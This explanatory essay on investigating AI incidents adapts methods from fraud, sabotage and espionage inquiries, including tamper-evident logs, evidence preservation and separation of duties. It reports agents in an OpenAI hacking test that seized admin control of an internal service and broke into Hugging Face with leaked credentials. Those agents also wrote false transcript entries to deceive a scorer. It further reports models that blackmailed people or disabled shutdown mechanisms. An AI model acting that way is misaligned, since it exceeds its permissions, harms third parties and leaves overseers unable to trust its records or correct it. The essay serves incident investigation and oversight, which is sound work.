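# Investigating AI incidents when the system may have acted on its own aims: lessons from fraud, sabotage and espionage inquiries

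## How investigating a suspect differs from investigating an accident

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or nearly does. Investigators can draw on two older kinds of inquiry. Accident investigators, especially in aviation, work out why something went wrong so that it does not happen again. Investigators of fraud, sabotage and espionage also want to know what happened, but they have to allow for the possibility that someone acted on purpose and is covering it up. Software failures have been treated as accidents because an ordinary faulty program hides nothing. But some AI systems can now mislead the people who examine them, and an investigator who assumes good faith throughout may never detect the deception.

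### What an accident inquiry takes for granted

Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for investigating accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted standards for accident inquiries in 1951. The current text is ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Identifying a cause, as Annex 13 defines the term, does not assign fault. Any court case must be separate from the investigation, and the investigating authority may not publish the names of the people involved.

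Pilots, controllers and mechanics know things that no instrument records, and they talk more freely when their words are unlikely to be used against them in court. ICAO therefore reserves witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the damage to the current investigation and later ones.

European law relies even more visibly on the people involved. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), any person involved who knows of an accident or serious incident must report it without delay. The same people must preserve documents and recordings, and in particular must keep recorded conversations from being erased after the flight. "Person involved" covers the crew, the owner, the operator, the manufacturer and the mechanics, so those whose errors may have caused the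 crash also look after much of the evidence until investigators arrive. This works as long as most of them want safe aircraft more than they fear the truth, a condition that suspected embezzlers would be unlikely to meet in a fraud inquiry.

Air accident investigators must guard wreckage against theft and unauthorised access, and if they suspect "unlawful interference" with the flight, such as sabotage, they must alert the security authorities at once. But safety and security inquiries have not always worked well together. After some recent accidents with suspected links to unlawful interference, the safety investigation ended early or passed entirely to other organisations, and the safety report came late or never. In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 in response, and the changes apply from November 2028.

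### What changes when someone may be hiding something

Fraud examiners set out to find a culprit if there is one. In *Planning and Conducting a Fraud Examination* (2026), a chapter of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' manual, the aims of an examination include identifying the people responsible, and examiners should assume from the outset that the case will end in legal proceedings. According to a comparison in the Journal of Accountancy, fraud examination is adversarial, unlike auditing, and its objective is to "affix blame".

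ACFE teaches the method through a real case with the names changed. An anonymous supplier telephones a textbook publisher and complains that the purchasing manager has been forcing him out of its business for years. He may just have a grudge, but the examiner tests the worst explanation that fits, which is that the manager is taking kickbacks. The examiner checks whether one vendor gets an unusually large share of the orders, whether competitors quote less for the same paper, and whether the manager lives beyond their salary. Price quotes, public records and discreet inquiries can settle all of this without the examiner asking the manager anything. Examiners usually interview the main suspect last.

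A saboteur or spy may have spent years inside the organisation that is investigating them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, cites Robert Hanssen, a senior official at the US Federal Bureau of Investigation who passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state and escaped detection for decades. It also cites Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. Both men were authorised to use the systems they misused.

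Once concealment is possible, much of what an accident investigator can count on goes:

- Records stop being neutral. The suspect may have written, edited or deleted them, so the investigator needs some copy or counterpart that the suspect could not reach.
- The best-informed witness may be the culprit.
- Openness has a price. Announcing an inquiry gives the suspect time to destroy evidence and prepare a story.
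- A clean result proves less, since successful concealment produces one too. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on applying personnel security to AI, warn that organisations mistake absence of evidence for evidence of absence and so systematically underestimate how much insiders do.
- The suspect adapts to whatever the investigator does. A cracked turbine blade does not.
- A wrong answer can ruin an innocent person. Fraud examiners therefore need "predication" for every step, meaning circumstances that would lead a reasonable, trained and prudent person to believe that fraud has occurred, is occurring or will occur. They must also look for evidence that no fraud took place.

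Ordinary employees can hide a lot of wrongdoing. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. These figures exclude undetected fraud, and ACFE concedes that deception may make the true extent impossible to measure.

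### Agents and the records they leave

The AI systems that matter most here are agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to produce more text. On its own it can only write, so developers connect its output to other software. When the model writes a command in the right form, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Each action taken this way is a tool call.

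Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. It may be incomplete or misleading. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results.

An agent's transcript contains both a record of events, like a flight recorder's, and the suspect's own account. The tool calls and their results show what the agent did, provided nobody has tampered with the record. The chain of thought is the agent's account of its reasoning. Martin and Mercer caution that a model produces this account by the same statistical prediction as the rest of its text, so nobody should read it as a literal picture of how the model reached its conclusion. They add that people's explanations of their own decisions afterwards may be no more accurate, even when sincere.

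*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics" (the investigation of why a model took a troubling action), gives the example of an agent that deletes a piece of code that monitors it. The deletion looks the same whether the agent was trying to make the program faster or to escape monitoring. If it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will work around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

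Investigators need to distinguish misalignment from mistakes. A harmful act is misalignment if the system knew the act went against what its users or developers wanted, and a mistake if it did not. (Pistillo and colleagues use "misalignment" more broadly, for any case where a model's goals, and so its actions, deviate from what people intended.) An agent pursues its own aims when it works towards goals that its developer and user did not give it and would not approve. This is separate from misalignment, because an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to finish its assigned job commits a misaligned act without having any such goal.

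### Why an agent resembles an insider

An insider is someone with authorised access who uses it to cause harm. Security services and large employers manage this risk through personnel security, the vetting and monitoring of people they trust. Martin and Mercer, one of whom used to head the British government's authority on personnel security, define a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust by acting in ways that could harm it. They argue that the definition works for AI if "person" is changed to "entity". They then compare human and AI insiders on the features that distinguish human cases from each other, including how deliberate the harm is, whether an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it and how much access the insider has.

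AI systems resemble employees most closely in their access. Organisations deploy AI systems to process large volumes of data quickly, so they have to give the systems access to that data. Employees tend to accumulate access because they keep old permissions when they change jobs, and some persuade colleagues to grant them more. Martin and Mercer expect that an AI system could do the same, for instance by telling a systems manager that it cannot finish its task without new permissions.

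In their memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues argue that in US government work the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. They define insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends the damage. AI models now have that access, since they run on the US military's classified networks, and the military's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have also leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work, lied and tried to disable oversight. This evidence comes mostly from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues grant that models need not act the same way in deployment. Most official definitions of an insider still refer to a person, so the programmes that watch for insiders may not cover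 AI.

The memorandum's definition of insider risk includes unwitting harm, so an agent can count as an insider risk before anyone has established what it knew. That suits the memorandum's purpose, which is to get AI models tested, monitored and controlled. The comparison with human insiders has to be closer when investigating an agent after an incident, because investigators also need to establish what the agent knew.

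### Where the comparison is weak

Human inquiries rely on facts about people that are easy to overlook because everyone shares them, such as that people earn and spend money. The examiner in the purchasing case could search property records and vehicle titles for unexplained wealth, but a model has no salary and buys no property. Threats and bargains also have much less effect on a model, which has no career and no fear of prison. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary measures, but they consider it unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable.

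Motive is even harder to establish, because an AI system may act for reasons a human employee wouldn't have. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put fake defamatory material about itself in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, the model made up different results. This looked like deception to protect Anthropic, but a closer look showed that the model had taken the material for a "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, which it had been trained to ignore.

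*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also recounts experiments in which models blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. Self-preservation, the obvious motive for a person, was apparently not the reason. Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction from the prompt, which told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. Neither result explains the remaining 18%, which is still a high rate. The experiments also complicate Martin and Mercer's judgment in early 2025 that an AI system was unlikely to turn hostile solely because somebody was about to decommission it, since hostile acts did occur in that situation.

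Investigators may be wrong to look for a single coherent motive, because one part of a model's internals can drive an action while another represents a negative judgment of it. The essay therefore treats a motivation as any simple, easily described factor that helps explain what the model does across many contexts. Investigators can use this definition to make and test predictions without settling what, if anything, the model wants.

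Many copies of the same model can act at once, in different places and for different users. These copies could settle on the same course of action without communicating, whereas employees who collude usually have to communicate, which may leave traces. Removing the copy responsible also doesn't solve the problem, because the other copies have the same dispositions.

An investigator can restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, alter a sentence and see whether the behaviour changes, which is impossible with a human suspect. In one study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, models that were solving mathematics problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, even when told not to. The behaviour disappeared once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems, which suggests that conflicting instructions had confused the models. This kind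 of replay requires the transcript and a snapshot of the files as they were at the time. Any live outside services the agent used may be impossible to recreate, and the model may also recognise the replay as a test.

So far, agents have mostly overstepped their limits while trying to complete assigned tasks. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview traced overly aggressive actions to an overzealous drive to complete the user's goals. The same was mostly true of the 2026 incidents, which involved OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Investigators still need to prepare for an agent acting wholly on its own aims, and to do so before an incident, because a capable agent of that kind would probably act where it could plausibly deny any intent, and missing records cannot be created afterwards.

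How much of the older craft will help has to be settled practice by practice. Take deterrence. Organisations discourage would-be insiders by making them feel likely to be caught, which relies on a fear of consequences that a model may not have. Martin and Mercer would aim the message instead at outsiders who might try to recruit or manipulate an AI system, and who do have something to lose. The same questions apply to every other practice:

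- What does it rely on in people?
- Does that hold for an AI system?
- If not, what could replace it?

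## Keeping records the investigated system cannot alter

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what that others can check later. Most organisations keep one for everyday reasons such as billing and fault-finding, and it becomes evidence only after something has gone wrong. If the suspect had access to the record, investigators must first find out whether anyone has changed it.

### What to log and where to put it

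A useful log entry shows which account acted, what it did, the result, the time, and the machine or network address it acted from. The log should also include failed attempts and any access to the log itself. A string of refused logins may be the only early trace of an insider looking for a way in. Every person and program needs a separate account, because when ten administrators share a password, the log can only show that one of them acted.

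Where a log is kept matters at least as much as how detailed it is, because a suspect who administers a machine can edit any log on it. The usual remedy is to copy each entry immediately to a separate machine on which the suspect has no account. A suspect who controls the first machine can still stop sending entries or send false ones, but cannot change the entries already copied, and a sudden stop in entries is a warning sign.

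Append-only storage adds another barrier by accepting new entries but blocking changes to old ones and their deletion, at least until a fixed period has passed. A printer that puts each entry on paper is a crude version, and many cloud storage services offer append-only storage as a setting. An administrator who can shorten the period or close the storage account can still get rid of the evidence, so the protection depends on who holds those powers.

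### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on the whole log up to that point.

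A toy version calculates each entry's hash by multiplying the previous hash (0 for the first entry) by 7, adding the number of files in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. For example, an administrator might copy 120 files, delete 45 and then download 310.

| Entry | Files | Original hash | After changing 45 to 5 and recalculating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied | 120 | 120 | 120 |
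| 2. Deleted | 45 | 885 | 845 |
| 3. Downloaded | 310 | 505 | 225 |

If the administrator changes only the 45 to 5, an investigator who recalculates entry 2 gets 7 × 120 + 5 = 845, while the log still has 885. The administrator can replace 885 with 845, but then entry 3 doesn't match, because 7 × 845 + 310 = 6,225, which gives 225, and the log has 505. Once the administrator changes 505 to 225, every hash fits again. A computer can recalculate even a very long chain quickly, so a chain stored entirely where the suspect can alter it will catch only a suspect who fails to update the later hashes.

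The remedy is for someone outside to keep a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor noted 505 at the end of the day, the edit can be detected because the rewritten chain ends in 225. The auditor can also use the copy to detect that entries have been removed from the end of the log. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in 885. Entries made since the last copy aren't protected in this way, so copies need to be frequent.

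(The toy rule itself would be useless in practice. An entry of 1,045 deleted files also gives 885.)

Hash chains show whether an entry has changed since someone wrote it, but not whether it was true in the first place. This further limit matters in the OpenAI case below.

### The logic bomb at UBS PaineWebber

Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, had the kind of access that makes an insider hard to catch. He resigned on 22 February 2002 after receiving a bonus of $32,500 instead of the $50,000 he expected. On 4 March, his logic bomb, code that lies dormant until a set moment, began deleting files on more than 1,000 of the firm's computers. His motive was a grievance over pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the sentencing, *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006). He had also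 bought over $21,000 of options that would pay out if the parent company's shares fell. The shares held steady, but the damage cost the firm more than $3 million.

The attack had destroyed much of the evidence on the machines it hit. Keith Jones, the prosecution's forensic expert, testified that exact copies of the damaged servers would have been of little use because the files were gone. The trade publication Bank Systems & Technology reported that Jones used surviving records to trace connections from Duronio's home internet address, through the company's remote-access network, to the servers that held the code, at the times when someone created or modified it. He used logs of remote connections, logins and logouts, and switches from an ordinary account to the "root" account, which has full control of the system. Conference slides by Belani and Jones (2007) list the rest of the evidence,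 including 20 backup tapes from the relevant servers, copies of Duronio's home computer disks, and a printout of the logic bomb from his bedroom dresser.

The defence disputed that Duronio was the person using the account. Its expert testified that logs of any kind are poor forensic evidence. Network Computing reported that its lawyer argued the firm's security had so many holes that nobody could tell who might have "masqueraded" as Duronio. The objection has some force, because a log identifies an account and somebody else may have used it. But to blame an impostor, the defence also had to explain the printout, the home computers and the bet against the shares. In July 2006 a jury convicted Duronio of securities fraud and computer fraud, and acquitted him on two counts of mail fraud. He was sentenced to 97 months in prison.

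UBS and its contractor had destroyed a former colleague's hard drives. Duronio, who blamed a co-worker for the attack, appealed partly because of this. The appeal court upheld his conviction. Judge McKee (2009), in *USA v. Duronio*, relied on the trial judge's findings that UBS had acted independently of the government and that the defence had not shown bad faith. The ruling settled the legal question, but nobody can now check what was on the drives.

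### What to save after an AI incident

Agents leave more kinds of evidence than an ordinary server does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework for finding the causes of agent incidents, calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Each helps to test a different explanation. The chain of thought may show how hidden instructions on a web page misled the agent. Documentation may reveal a badly written system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Information about the tools may show that the software connecting them to the model failed to pass on an error message the agent needed. Public incident databases usually lack such material because much of it is sensitive and reporting is voluntary.

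Anyone who hopes to replay the run later needs at least:

- **The transcript.** It should include the system prompt, any documents the agent retrieved, the result of every tool call and a time for each action.
- **File-system snapshots.** An agent changes its surroundings as it works, so one copy from the end of the run will not show what it faced at the start.
- **The model version.** This means the exact weights, the numbers that training produced, with a hash to show that nobody has swapped them. A product name is not enough, because a provider may update the model behind it without notice.
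- **The settings.** These include the random seed, the controls on how the model picks its words, and the agent's permissions.

Even then the replay may come out differently, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

Some of this evidence lasts for years and some for less than a second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose collecting the shortest-lived first, as investigators of ordinary computers already do. Their order is:

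1. The working memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite
2. The full text in front of the model, including its instructions and any retrieved documents
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The memory of the computer that runs the agent software
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The document stores that the model searches
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and any memory it keeps between tasks
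8. The model's weights
9. The training data and the history of how the developer made the model

Investigators can rarely recover the first three after an incident unless someone had already set up the means to capture them. The last two survive well, but usually only the developer has them, so an outside investigator often cannot verify that the model being examined is the one that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to issue a verifiable, timestamped statement that ties a behaviour to the exact model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. They describe their whole procedure as a first scaffold, which nobody has yet evaluated across a body of real investigations.

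This collection order covers evidence that fades by itself. An agent that may still be running could also delete evidence, so investigators need to collect anything it can reach sooner. A log that would normally last for months could disappear in the agent's next tool call. Shutting the agent down prevents this but also wipes the chip memory, which comes first in the order. Cutting off its network access and freezing its machine, where the equipment allows it, preserves more evidence.

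### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) both appeared on 26 August and describe what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

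Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages to one another. Stuck agents searched for other routes and found Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Because all the agents used it, they could leave messages for each other there.

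Agents had been doing this in training since May, and OpenAI missed several chances to stop it. An internal team saw some of the messages in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that staff did not need to stop it. On 4 July heavy agent traffic took the service down, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages meant.

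On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on the rebuilt service. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents gave each other assignments, put individual agents in charge of shared resources and vetoed each other's plans. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

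The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they spent days working on ways to deceive the scorer.

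The agents turned to Hugging Face, which hosts data from AI tests, to look for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next morning agents began to extract data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board soon joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

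Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the following day, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led it back to the ExploitGym agents only on 19 July. Responders preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, which connected the two inquiries.

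### Why the agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The model found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. It judged the main motive to be understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully and warn that the two main motives are hard to tell apart. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, describing the agents as trying to find or steal the answers. Both accounts say the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

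Agents often wrote that the attack was outside what they were supposed to do. One explained why it went on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that reasons like this has knowingly committed a misaligned act. A few agents held back, including one that judged the attack malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

It is harder to say whether any of the agents had aims of their own. Most were trying to pass the test they had been set, so they were pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means. But some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to improvised channels. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for breaking out of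 the intended set-up. These explanations are plausible, but the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

### How far the records could be trusted

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in doing this. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done.

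All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. When agents explained why they had made them, the reason was to deceive the automated scorer. There were only a few weak signs that agents were hiding anything from people. The clearest was that they attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they sent to Hugging Face. The agents also showed no interest in disguising their chain of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that too. The investigators were lucky that the agents left it undisguised, because they relied on this written reasoning to learn what the agents were trying to do.

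The true share is probably higher than 7%, since the search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. Skilful falsification might also leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had become that skilled, they would expect to have seen moderately skilful attempts first, and they saw none. This is reasonable evidence, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and that the investigators could see them doing so.

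OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, who did not see OpenAI's report before publication, found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These findings appear to conflict, though both could be true if the monitors use a different log. Neither report says they do. Wijk and colleagues' account is the stronger one on whether the transcripts contained false entries, because it gives a count and describes individual cases.

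Wijk and colleagues found no case up to 13 July in which an agent had changed an entry after the event. The false entries were false when written, so a hash chain would have preserved them along with the true ones. Only a slip by the agent, or a second record of the same action from a system it could not access, would reveal them.

The investigators also needed to know how much was missing from the agents' transcripts, so they compared them with a copy of the message board. If the transcripts were complete, the investigators should be able to trace every message on the board to the agent that wrote it. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. In an early test, Wijk and colleagues could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to a transcript in that set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced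 a quarter of them. It then supplied a much larger set, selected with a simple search for any transcript that mentioned the message board.

With the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding file transfers, and used AI models to search for the source of each. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced the message. For another six they identified the agent but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing, and for one they found nothing. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. "Well over 95%" is slightly too strong if it rests on this sample alone, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%. The test also starts from messages, so it cannot detect an agent that read the board and acted without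 posting, or one that communicated elsewhere. Separate searches found other channels, which seemed to carry a small minority of the traffic.

Even basic facts, such as when an action happened, took work to recover. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct those in the time available. The investigators looked for points where a transcript happened to show the time and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

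Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July and no messages from the ten days leading up to it, so they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing from that period. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by then they had gained administrator access to the service that held it. The investigators had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and they think later changes are unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them. But they could not check this because they had no transcripts from 19 July, when the agents' access was at its widest.

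## Dividing duties so that no one can act and hide it

Once the agents in the OpenAI incident had administrator access to the service that held their message board, they could both act and alter the evidence of their actions. Organisations guard against this among staff through separation of duties, which divides a process so that no one person or system can both carry out an act and control its record.

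In a small company, one clerk might approve a supplier's invoice, another send the payment, and a third compare the bank statement with the accounts. A clerk who invents a supplier can then succeed only if the others join in or fail to notice. Banks similarly have front-office traders make the deals, while back-office staff confirm each deal with the other party, move the money and keep the books.

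### Nick Leeson and account 88888

Nick Leeson both traded futures for the British merchant bank Barings in Singapore and ran the back office there. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995. It lost £827 million at first and £927 million in the end, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The official inquiry was the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

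Leeson's business was supposed to be almost free of risk. He would buy a contract on one exchange, sell the same kind on another, and keep the small difference in price. Since every purchase had a matching sale, it should hardly have mattered whether the market rose or fell. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that uses the Board's figures, sets these reported positions beside the real ones, which were unauthorised trades in account 88888. Put together from press reports of the inquiry and later accounts, the scheme worked like this:

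1. Leeson booked unauthorised trades to account 88888. It was nominally an error account, a place to hold mistaken trades until someone corrected them. Losses collected there while his official trading showed profits.
2. Exchanges demand cash deposits, called margin, to cover open positions. Leeson asked London for the money and said it was for clients' trades, and London sent it, as Treasury Today recounts.
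3. He set one client's position off against another's, which hid how much Barings really held, and he fed false information to the Singapore exchange.
4. He told staff to shred one copy of the paperwork for account 88888 and to give him the other. He also falsified information for the external auditors. The Independent took these details, and those in step 3, from the inquiry's report and documents.

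An independent back-office manager would have received that paperwork and had good reason to ask who owned such large positions. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament, according to its official record, Hansard (1995), that some information about the account was also available in London but nobody analysed it. Managers also failed to question extraordinary profits from trading they believed to be riskless. Throughout 1994, nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for what Leeson was doing.

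The bank's internal audit in July 1994 found no unauthorised trades, but warned that Leeson's double role let him make a trade and then adjust it on his own instructions. Managers ignored the warning, according to Pirani's *Case Study*, published by a risk-management company. The head of the Singapore office agreed to split the roles only in early February 1995, about three weeks before the collapse.

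Leeson later said that the first time he hid a loss, he did not expect to get away with it for more than two days. When nobody noticed, he grew confident that nobody would. The Independent reported that the Board could not determine his motives or rule out that others had been involved.

### Jérôme Kerviel and the 74 alerts

Société Générale, a large French bank, had separate departments for trading, settlement, accounting and risk, but still lost €4.9 billion through one trader. The fullest account is *Mission Green* (2008), by the bank's own inspectors.

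Jérôme Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which let customers bet on a share or an index while paying only part of its price. He was supposed to offset the risk these warrants created for his bank. Instead he made one-way bets on share indices, and these bets reached €30 billion in October 2007 and €49 billion in January 2008.

Kerviel hid his real trades behind fictitious ones. If a trader buys €1 billion of index futures and also enters a fictitious sale of the same size, the system adds the two together and shows no exposure. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades of this kind and another 115 that hid profits and losses. Those 115 were entered in pairs, such as a purchase of 2,266,500 shares at €63 and a sale of the same shares at €53, which produced a false loss of €22.7 million. Kerviel cancelled the fictitious trades before anyone confirmed or settled them.

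Kerviel's manager checked that the desk's net position stayed under its €125 million limit, which it nearly always did because of the fictitious trades. The inspectors concluded that the manager would have caught the fraud by regularly checking individual trades and where the profits came from. The desk had no manager for two and a half months in early 2007, and in March Kerviel himself signed off the earnings of his main trading account.

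The control departments noticed oddities. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between mid-2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 of these directly to the fraud, 25 indirectly and 10 not at all.

| What staff were checking | Alerts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | They blamed recurring faults in recording trades and made sure the figures returned to normal |
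| New trades, and whether trading records matched the back office's | 16 | They followed procedure but did not test Kerviel's explanations |
| Whether trading records matched the accounts | 13 | They accepted his corrections, even improbable ones, and managers who heard of the problem did not react |
| Account balances | 7 | They checked only that management data explained the balances |
| Whether records matched those of other companies in the group | 5 | They accepted that someone had entered the wrong trading partner |
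| Other | 8 | Seven led nowhere, and one, about the bank's capital requirements in January 2008, led to the discovery |

Some of these alerts look alarming even in isolation. In July 2007 staff found a €7 billion trade with a fictitious trading partner. Another trade was due to mature on a Saturday. But the fictitious trades came in several forms, so different teams handled them, and each team closed its own case. The inspectors found that staff mostly followed the rules, which did not require them to verify an explanation or tell a manager about a large anomaly. An outside review by PricewaterhouseCoopers also found that the control departments lacked the resources for the volume of trading, according to the Risk.net article *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

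Staff's questions also kept ending up with Kerviel, who answered with lies and, on seven occasions, forged emails. When staff asked his trading assistant about one discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged. Staff could have mistaken this for a second opinion, because the assistant belonged to the operations division and was supposed to be a first check on the trader.

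The inspectors suspected that the assistant was knowingly involved in the fraud. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and, on 31 December 2007, emailed Kerviel the figure €1,464,129,513, close to the €1,487 million that the inspectors later calculated as his hidden profit. An assistant who entered whatever the trader asked for might have left much of the same evidence, though the email is harder to explain. The inspectors could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts.

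*Mission Green* is the bank's own account, and the bank had an interest in who was blamed. Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew about his excesses, and they denied it. Mediapart, a French news site, quotes a report that found it "barely plausible" that his direct superior was unaware, given the number of alerts. If the superiors did know, better record-keeping would not have helped much, because the people who were supposed to act on the records had chosen not to.

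### Why some employers insist on leave

Kerviel's managers raised his reluctance to take leave four times, in February and November 2007 and in two annual appraisals. He repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and they did not pursue the matter.

Mandatory leave works against frauds that need constant attention. Kerviel had to cancel fictitious trades before their checks fell due, enter new ones and answer questions about the old ones. The inspectors thought this was probably a major workload on top of his real job. A stand-in would have found trades that made no sense and received queries about them. Leave only works this way if someone independent does the job and the absent employee can't do it remotely. If Kerviel's assistant was an accomplice, two weeks under the assistant might have exposed nothing.

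Only 27% of the defrauded organisations in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2026 study had job rotation or mandatory leave. Those with either policy had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 at the others, and the typical fraud lasted 8 months instead of 12. Employers that enforce these policies probably have other good controls too, so the policies may not explain the difference.

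An operator can do something similar with an agent by pausing it and giving its work to a different model. A second copy of the same model would be a poor replacement because it might continue any misconduct the first had begun. The operator also has to stop any programs the agent has started, since they can keep running without it. In the OpenAI incident, a program started by one agent posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Wijk and colleagues thought it more likely that the transcript was incomplete than that the agent had stopped.

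### What collusion costs

Separation of duties assumes that the second person won't join in. ACFE's figures suggest how expensive it is when they do:

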